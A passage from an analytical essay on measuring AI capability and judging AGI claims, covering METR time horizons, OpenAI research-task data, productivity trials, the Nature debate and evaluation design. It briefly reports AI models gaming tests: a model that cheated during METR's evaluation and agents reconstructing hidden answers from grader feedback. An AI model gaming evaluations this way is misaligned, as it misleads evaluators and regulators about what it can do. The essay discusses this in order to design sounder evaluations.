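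Five tasks are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. If a model completes three of five tasks that each take people 20 hours, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. With β = 1, those rates imply horizons of about three and a half hours and 360 hours, respectively. Shorter tasks narrow the range, but they provide little information about the upper limit once a model passes nearly all of them. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated during the evaluation.

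In 2024, a model that failed almost every task longer than an hour clearly could not do a week's work by itself, and a regulator could rely on that. A model that passes almost everything might have a horizon of 12 hours or 60, so the test can still show a minimum level of ability but no longer a maximum. A model that could manage month-long projects might get much the same results on the old tasks as one that could manage two-day projects.

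Anthropic ran into this difficulty when Opus 4.6 reached the top of its tests for automated research. The company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. They may well have been right, but their answer was the opinion of the company's own staff rather than a measurement.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. If METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than a year and a half of one person's full-time labour. The best models might pass many of those tasks before the testers finished preparing them.

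### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published its latest position on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. The full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 46 hours by Astra's release in September, so the new result is close to the trend. However, the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than METR's earlier figures.

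METR also included tasks that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would be easier to interpret with a human comparison, because METR's staff might not find most human researchers' proposals useful either.

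A likely reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but do much worse when a task requires strategic judgement or anticipating what an opponent will do.

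This gives some support to Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which developers have to invest in each ability separately. But the weaker ability is improving too. At designing evaluations, models went from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" with Opus 5.5. This could be because skills from mathematics and programming carry over slowly, or because developers have begun to train judgement directly, and the trend alone doesn't show which.

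Some critics think that even the longest of METR's tasks differ too much from real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the original tasks rarely involve scarce resources or costly mistakes, and never involve working with others. METR itself lists these differences. It also explains that its human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and that an employee who knows the code may finish a two-hour task much faster.

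### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for tasks that the company's researchers actually wanted done. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. Using a different method, and after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible tasks, Naam gets the same 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. These horizons are far shorter than the working week METR reports for Astra. Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress badly misrepresent what AI can do in practice.

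Part of the discrepancy comes from whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a field may need only a tenth of the time METR's testers take. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task it rates at two hours could take METR's testers as long as 20. That would account for most of the difference between two hours and a 40-hour week. The rest probably comes from vague instructions, unfamiliar internal software and standards that no automatic test checks.

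Agents' success rates varied with the kind of task as well as its length. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis. The average of 46 percent would be a poor guide for a researcher deciding which tasks to give an agent.

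The average success rate can also change even if the models stay the same. If researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and code-serving tasks, agents with these success rates complete 52 percent. If three quarters of the tasks are monitoring, the same agents complete 65.5 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also have hidden progress, since people tend to give harder work to assistants they have learned to trust.

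It would help to know how often a human colleague completes such tasks without asking a question. Some requests are too vague for anyone to complete as written, so the human figure must be below 100 percent. Without that figure, we can tell from the 46 percent result that agents do a lot of useful research work, but not how far they are from human level.

Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This is a strong endorsement, although developers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work. The researchers who handled Astra's initial training said all its core ideas came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

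The effect on a company's overall progress is harder to isolate. Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR judged AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report.

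### Freelance work and the wider economy

Most paid work doesn't involve building AI. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested agents on the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result. The best agent met that standard in 2.5 percent of projects, although leading models already scored highly on many academic tests. The figure is too old to describe today's models, but it shows that testing whole jobs can expose weaknesses that separate questions miss, such as delivering an excellent building design in a file the client can't open.

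AI's effects on the whole economy are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on November 9, 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These increases come from spending on AI rather than from the work it does, and Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from AI itself as "debatable and not large".

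This could happen even if the systems are capable. Astra had been available for only two months when Furman wrote, and companies need time to choose tools, train staff, rewrite contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories had electric motors decades before they got the full benefit, which required new buildings and a different way of organising the work. Other steps in a process can also limit the gains. If AI cuts the time to design a medical device from six months to one week but approval still takes two years, patients get the device less than six months earlier.

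Even substantial time savings can be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose AI saves a third of the time on tasks that make up 6 percent of all paid work. The same output then takes 2 percent less labour. Spread over five years, that is a gain of about 0.4 percent a year, which ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide.

Slow adoption becomes a less convincing explanation for a lack of economic change as time passes. If systems that met OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI were cheap and legal to use, companies that adopted them should eventually drive out those that did not. A few months of little economic change is therefore almost no evidence that the systems fall short of the definition, but ten years of it would be good evidence.

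Large economic effects would not prove that a system is generally intelligent either. Spreadsheets changed the work of nearly every accountant, even though they are narrow tools. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, which shows that the agents are valuable in one of the places best prepared to use them. A hospital or a building firm would have to try the same agents on its own work to find out what they could do for it.

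## Human judgement: AGI declarations and mistaken beliefs about progress

People have to judge the work that no computer can grade and decide whether all the results together amount to AGI. Researchers can test these people's judgement too. In one well-known test, programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When they could, most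 chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still estimated that it had saved them 20 percent.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the results. Some said the work took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker.

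Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The two groups expected time savings of 39 and 38 percent, and were further off than the developers. A widespread assumption that AI saves time could have misled all of them, so wishful thinking isn't needed to explain the mistake.

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, among programmers who knew large, complicated projects extremely well, so it does not show how current models affect programmers' work. The gap of 39 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what was measured is of more lasting interest, although it comes from only 16 people.

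### Why the experiment became hard to repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent).

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks from the study that they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer holds back three of those four, the measured saving is only 7 percent. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably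 larger than it measured.

Readers can also get such results wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster.

In a later pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant a randomly assigned AI model and eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but it only compares one model with another, on a single task that is easy to score.

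### Threefold, twelvefold and twofold

Surveys produce larger estimates of AI's productivity gains than experiments do. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both answers may be sincere. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week saves a lot of time, but the dashboard may not have been worth a week of work.

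Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. This is a reason for caution, although both results could be correct because the respondents were mostly different people doing different work. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value, and concluded that the two whose public output it could examine had both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

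Estimates were even higher at Anthropic, where employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, by contrast, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a company.

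The two figures could both be right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work and doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 of the original time. That is an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Outside observers made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much AI research would speed up. People who know how easily others exaggerate can become too cautious. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

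### ELIZA and programs with hopeful names

Computer scientists have known about such misjudgements since the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities because it talks like a person became known as the ELIZA effect.

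Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, thinks the ELIZA effect explains much of the excitement about them, according to R&D World. The effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from a conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. But the effect cannot explain a proof that a computer has checked line by line, because the check does not depend on anyone's impressions.

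Researchers can also mislead themselves with names. In a 1976 article, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that colleagues called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then half believed that the programs understood things or had goals. He suggested giving such parts meaningless names like G0034 and seeing whether they still seemed to understand anything.

The advice also applies to current terms. "Astra completed 55 hidden video games efficiently" is an impressive result, but it sounds less like the arrival of AGI than "Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3". Unflattering names can mislead in the same way. Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" assumes that it merely recombines its training text.

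The opposite habit, known as the AI effect, is to dismiss each new achievement by a machine. Chess is the standard example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who studies thinking in people and machines, predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue, which could do little except play chess, reached world-champion level, Hofstadter concluded that chess needed less thought than he had believed. He changed his standard, but he had stated the old one in advance and admitted that it had failed. A critic who had never said what chess would prove could have dismissed Deep Blue without admitting any mistake.

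### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they define general intelligence by breadth (abilities in many areas) and depth (strong performance within those areas). They do not require perfection, a human-like design or mastery of everything, since no person has all of these.

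Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single decisive test. The first level is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and pointed out that very few people reach the third. (The proofs of autumn 2026 arguably take AI to the third level in mathematics.)

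Their strongest argument is that fairness requires judging AI by the standard we apply to people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify understanding. We infer it from what people say and do, and "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". If a stranger won an olympiad medal, wrote good poetry and gave sound legal advice, nobody would ask for further proof of general intelligence.

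Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility in the real world, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. Its best argument is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people.

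The appeal to an original meaning is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but that definition does not depend on how an agent gets its results, so it does not support the demand for the right kind of process.

### Would the sceptics' standard rule out people too?

The objection that tests cannot prove general intelligence would, if taken literally, apply to humans too. An employer who hires an accountant on the basis of a degree certificate and an hour's conversation could not prove from these that the accountant will cope with an unusual tax case.

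In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a good reason to treat people and machines differently. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. We know a lot about which human abilities tend to occur together, so we learn more from an hour with a person than from an hour with a machine. We also have reason to suspect imitation in AI systems because developers train them on material that resembles the tests.

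This justifies asking for more evidence from machines, but not an unlimited amount. That difference matters less as researchers learn more about how a model's success on one task predicts its success on others. Maudlin goes further and, like Block, holds that output alone could never establish intelligence.

### Broad success with uneven reliability

Chen and colleagues respond to complaints that models make false statements by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases. But people often know when they might be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

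Two hypothetical advisers each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. The first marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so a client who checks those 100 is left with ten errors. The second sounds equally sure of every answer, so the client checks 100 at random and is left with about 45 errors. The first adviser is far more useful, although both are equally accurate.

Whether the second adviser has general intelligence depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues can say it does, since many confident and error-prone people are generally intelligent. The answer is less clear under OpenAI's charter, because a system that needs somebody to check everything is hardly "highly autonomous". Broad success is therefore enough to show general intelligence only if the definition doesn't require reliability, or if someone has compared the system's errors with those of people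 doing the same work.

### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to thinking AGI had arrived. At Astra's launch on September 3, he said "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which leaves readers to decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

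It is hard to tell which definition of AGI Brockman meant. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defines it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that an older definition required a system to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter instead requires the system to outperform people at "most" such work. Forlini adds that Brockman linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person would.

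In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said there had been no single moment that everyone agreed on. He thinks the real issue is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He does not mind if it does this by writing notes to itself, so he would presumably count those notes as part of its memory.

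Brockman's strongest argument is that one model can now do well at mathematics, programming, unfamiliar games and office software. That range is much broader than a chess computer's, and it was reasonable for him to become more confident after seeing it. But it falls short of the charter's standard of outperforming people at most work. OpenAI's own figures for October, in which agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, do not show that they meet it.

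Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has declared AGI more than once. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had been achieved, defining it as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World calls this definition modest, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The definition is also easy to meet by luck, because if millions of agents launch apps, one may succeed without being more able than the rest.

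On September 6 Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention the billion-dollar company this time. He offered no other definition of AGI, so no one can check the claim.

### Ten tasks and a wager

Marcus has at least put a standard in writing. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality:

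- follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize
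- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide whether AI has succeeded, and it will not count as success if each task needs a completely separate system. If AI succeeds by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Those stakes are fair only if the chance of success is about 91 percent.

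The bet has a deadline, a threshold and someone to apply it, which most statements about AGI lack. But it could easily fail to detect AGI. Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two, while the last four are at the limit of human ability. A system that could do everything ordinary adults and experts can do would score six and fail, because passing also requires two of the hardest four tasks, which almost no human could manage.

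In September, before the autumn's mathematical proofs, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI. AI systems now have a serious claim to meeting three: learning new video games, writing proofs that a computer can check, and making great discoveries, if the judges count mathematics as science. No panel has ruled on any of them yet.

### Who gains from which answer

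Huang's company, Nvidia, benefits if people believe its chips produced AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang was replying to that remark. OpenAI benefits if people think it is ahead, and selective reporting of scores can strengthen that impression.

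Critics have interests too. Marcus has argued for decades that this kind of AI has basic flaws, and would lose some of his standing if it turned out to be generally intelligent. Academics on both sides get attention for taking a bold position in a famous journal. Both sides of the *Nature* exchange also blame commercial interests for distorting the standard. Chen and colleagues think industry demands too much, such as perfect reliability, because it cares about profit, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues think commercial incentives have encouraged weaker definitions.

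These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but they don't show that anyone is dishonest or wrong. The people with the most at stake are often the best informed, because they can use a model months before outsiders. People with similar interests also disagree. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

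Investors' opinions about AI progress are useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of expected economic growth. If an impressive new model led investors to expect very fast growth from AGI, long-term rates should jump. Roytburg cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields instead fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major releases. Halperin takes this as a sign of disappointment, but the fall does not show that investors were unimpressed, because frightened investors also buy government bonds, which lowers yields.

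### Naming a result in advance

Motives are hard to see, so it helps to ask people which result would change their minds. Someone who can't name one is probably not basing their belief on evidence.

Pesce (2026) argues in *Quacks, Ergo Duck* that AI has become as hard to test as human intelligence, and that this difficulty itself proves that AGI exists. On this view, both good scores and the failure of the tests to measure anything support the claim. But many things that are hard to measure, such as the health of an economy, are not intelligent. A sceptic makes the same mistake in reverse if they treat every solved task as mere pattern matching and every unsolved one as proof that machines cannot think.

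A standard for AGI needs to be demanding as well as set in advance. The consultancy Forrester published its criteria in August 2025 and later applied them to Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It deserves credit for writing them down first, but its lowest stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to the opposite of what most people mean by general. Forrester also finds that Astra only just passes two of the three criteria, and that collaboration, the third, is still unreliable.

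The prediction also has to be precise enough to score. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews forecasts for that year. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet that an algorithm would prove theorems as competently as he could by the end of 2025, which was clear enough for the review to mark as false. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The review calls this mostly false but says it is difficult to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. A third forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Missing by less than a year, after allowing a 40 percent chance of being wrong, is not a sign of self-deception.

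People who name a result in advance may still change their standard afterwards, as Hofstadter did with chess. ARC Prize likewise acknowledged that it had wrongly expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. Such admissions are a good sign because they show that the evidence had some effect.

Someone who believes that Astra is AGI could predict that it will keep a small firm's accounts for three months with no more corrections than a human bookkeeper needs. A sceptic could agree that success would be surprising and say how many corrections would count as failure, so that the result could count against either of them.

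## How an evaluation could separate general ability from optimisation

A bet on one firm's accounts tests little besides bookkeeping. To find out whether a system has general ability, evaluators need to test many different abilities, make predictions in advance, and check whether the system has merely practised for the tests. Google DeepMind published a plan for part of this in March 2026.

### Google DeepMind's framework

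Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception: taking in images, sounds and text
- generation: producing speech, text and actions
- attention: focusing on what matters
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
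- problem solving: finding solutions in particular fields
- social cognition: interpreting social situations and responding appropriately

The last two draw on the other eight. The framework covers what a system can do but not how it does it, so a machine can score well without working like a brain.

Testers give the system a set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target one ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should stay secret, and an outside party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and others hard, because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. The format should also vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

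A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentages instead of one score. A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 10th in memory would average about 90, but the profile would show that it forgets things most people remember.

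Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores below the human median in any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real work. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want it examined further before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

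If scores on the ten faculties were normally distributed and correlated at about 0.5, as scores on other human ability tests are, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. An evaluator who required this for AGI would therefore reject a system with the same profile as a typical member of the sample.

Because the framework tests whole systems, including their built-in tools, testers have to decide separately for each test which tools to allow.

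Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks are not sufficient for their plan, because many of the good ones are public and there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions. They say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work. Reynolds gives an example of what can go wrong without such evidence. Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' design prevented hallucinations, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

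The framework's appendix also describes dozens of specific abilities, from judging the direction of a sound to remembering a planned errand. Even if the test questions stayed secret, a developer could generate training exercises for each ability.

### A fuller design

The experiments and audits of recent years suggest several additions, each of which deals with a known failure.

| Element | Failure it addresses |
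|---|---|
| New questions with independently checked answers | contamination and wrong answer keys |
| The same practice for every system | test-specific skill that only some systems have |
| Results with a common harness and with the provider's own | abilities that a harness hides or supplies |
| Several attempts at every task | lucky successes and occasional slips |
| Graders that the tested system cannot reach | reward hacking |
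| Publication of every run | selection of the best score |
| Predictions and pass marks set in advance | self-deception and shifting standards |

New questions need careful checking, because a wrong answer key can hide ability. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers from Yale University and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors. A leading model had scored about 32 percent on one benchmark, but after the researchers removed flawed problems, it solved 94.4 percent of the remaining 54 within four attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the second covers fewer problems and may allow more attempts, but the low original score reflected flaws in the benchmark more than the model's ability.

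Evaluators who give every system the same practice should also report each system's scores before that practice, because customers get the system in that state. If developers of commercial models do not let outsiders train them, evaluators can instead put the same worked examples in every system's instructions and give them to the human participants too. This only partly solves the problem, because a handful of examples cannot make up for a million practice problems.

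Evaluators should keep the grading software on a separate computer and withhold feedback until the test is over. Shao and colleagues mention another benchmark, EdgeBench, whose builders found agents reconstructing hidden answers from repeated feedback. To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues compare two results on the same task:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score without it

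In the cases where this comparison was possible, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1.00 means the whole score came from the shortcut. Evaluators could routinely repeat a sample of tasks with suspected shortcuts closed off.

Isolation does not help if the grader is unreliable, which is a particular danger when people or language models judge open-ended work. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of how far graders agreed beyond chance. Many of these evaluations also use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the model used.

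Such errors can build up. In Caban's illustration, a test loses 30 percent of its valid information through badly chosen tasks, 20 percent through simulated users and 25 percent through grading, which leaves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Caban presents the multiplication as a rule of thumb. If the three problems all affected the same tasks, 70 percent could remain.

Developers could make selective reporting harder by registering each run with the evaluator before it starts, so that outsiders can see if one is missing. Enthusiasts and sceptics should register their predictions at the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that governments name in advance the observations that should make them revise their plans. Its examples are an AI system completing weeks-long software projects on its own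 and AI automating more than half of AI research.

### Testing the test

Evaluators can check their design on systems whose abilities they already know. They could train an ordinary model as hard as they can on tasks that resemble the planned tests, then use unrelated tasks to confirm that its general ability has not improved. If this model passes, the tests produce false positives, and the evaluators have to change them before testing anything important.

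The opposite check is to give the tests to competent adults, using the same interface and graders. If many of them fail, a system with ordinary human abilities would probably fail too.

Researchers have run checks of the first kind on a small scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some older models extra practice and confirmed that their method removed the lead this produced. The tiny networks that solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and can do nothing else revealed a weakness in that test, but only years after Chollet published it.

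Testing one narrowly trained model is not enough to estimate how often such models wrongly pass. If evaluators build 20 of them and none passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14 percent (with 95 percent confidence). To show that the rate is below 5 percent with the same confidence, they would need to test 59 models and see no passes.

The models would also have to closely resemble what a developer could build. A laboratory with a billion dollars may find ways to prepare for the evaluation that evaluators with a small grant do not. A public prize for passing with a demonstrably narrow system would help by giving contestants a reason to look for tricks the evaluators missed.

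Commercial systems are usually both able and well practised, so evaluators should also include mixed cases. They could test one broadly able model before and after intensive practice on tasks similar to those in the test. If its score rises from 60 to 85 percent while its performance on unrelated work stays the same, evaluators would know that practice can add 25 points, and that a 10-point lead over another system may be weak evidence of greater general ability.

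### How much a pass should change someone's mind

These pass rates determine how strong the evidence is. Suppose that a system is either general or merely optimised for tests of this kind. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is general after it passes:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a general system passes) / (chance that an optimised system passes)

If a general system passes an evaluation 95 percent of the time and a system optimised for the metric passes 60 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the tested system is general by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that it was general (odds of 1 to 4) should now think the chance is about 28 percent. If better safeguards reduce the optimised system's pass rate to 5 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by 19, and the same person should move from 20 to about 83 percent.

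Failing the weaker test multiplies the odds of general ability by 0.05/0.40, which lowers the chance from 20 to 3 percent. Failing the stronger one lowers it to about 1 percent. Failing an easy test can therefore be good evidence that a system lacks general ability, even when passing it would be poor evidence of that ability.

Using many weak tests may not make up for their weakness. Ten passes on tests that each multiply the odds by 1.6 would together multiply them by roughly 100 only if an optimised system's result on one test didn't help predict its results on the others, which is unlikely when the tests share a weakness.

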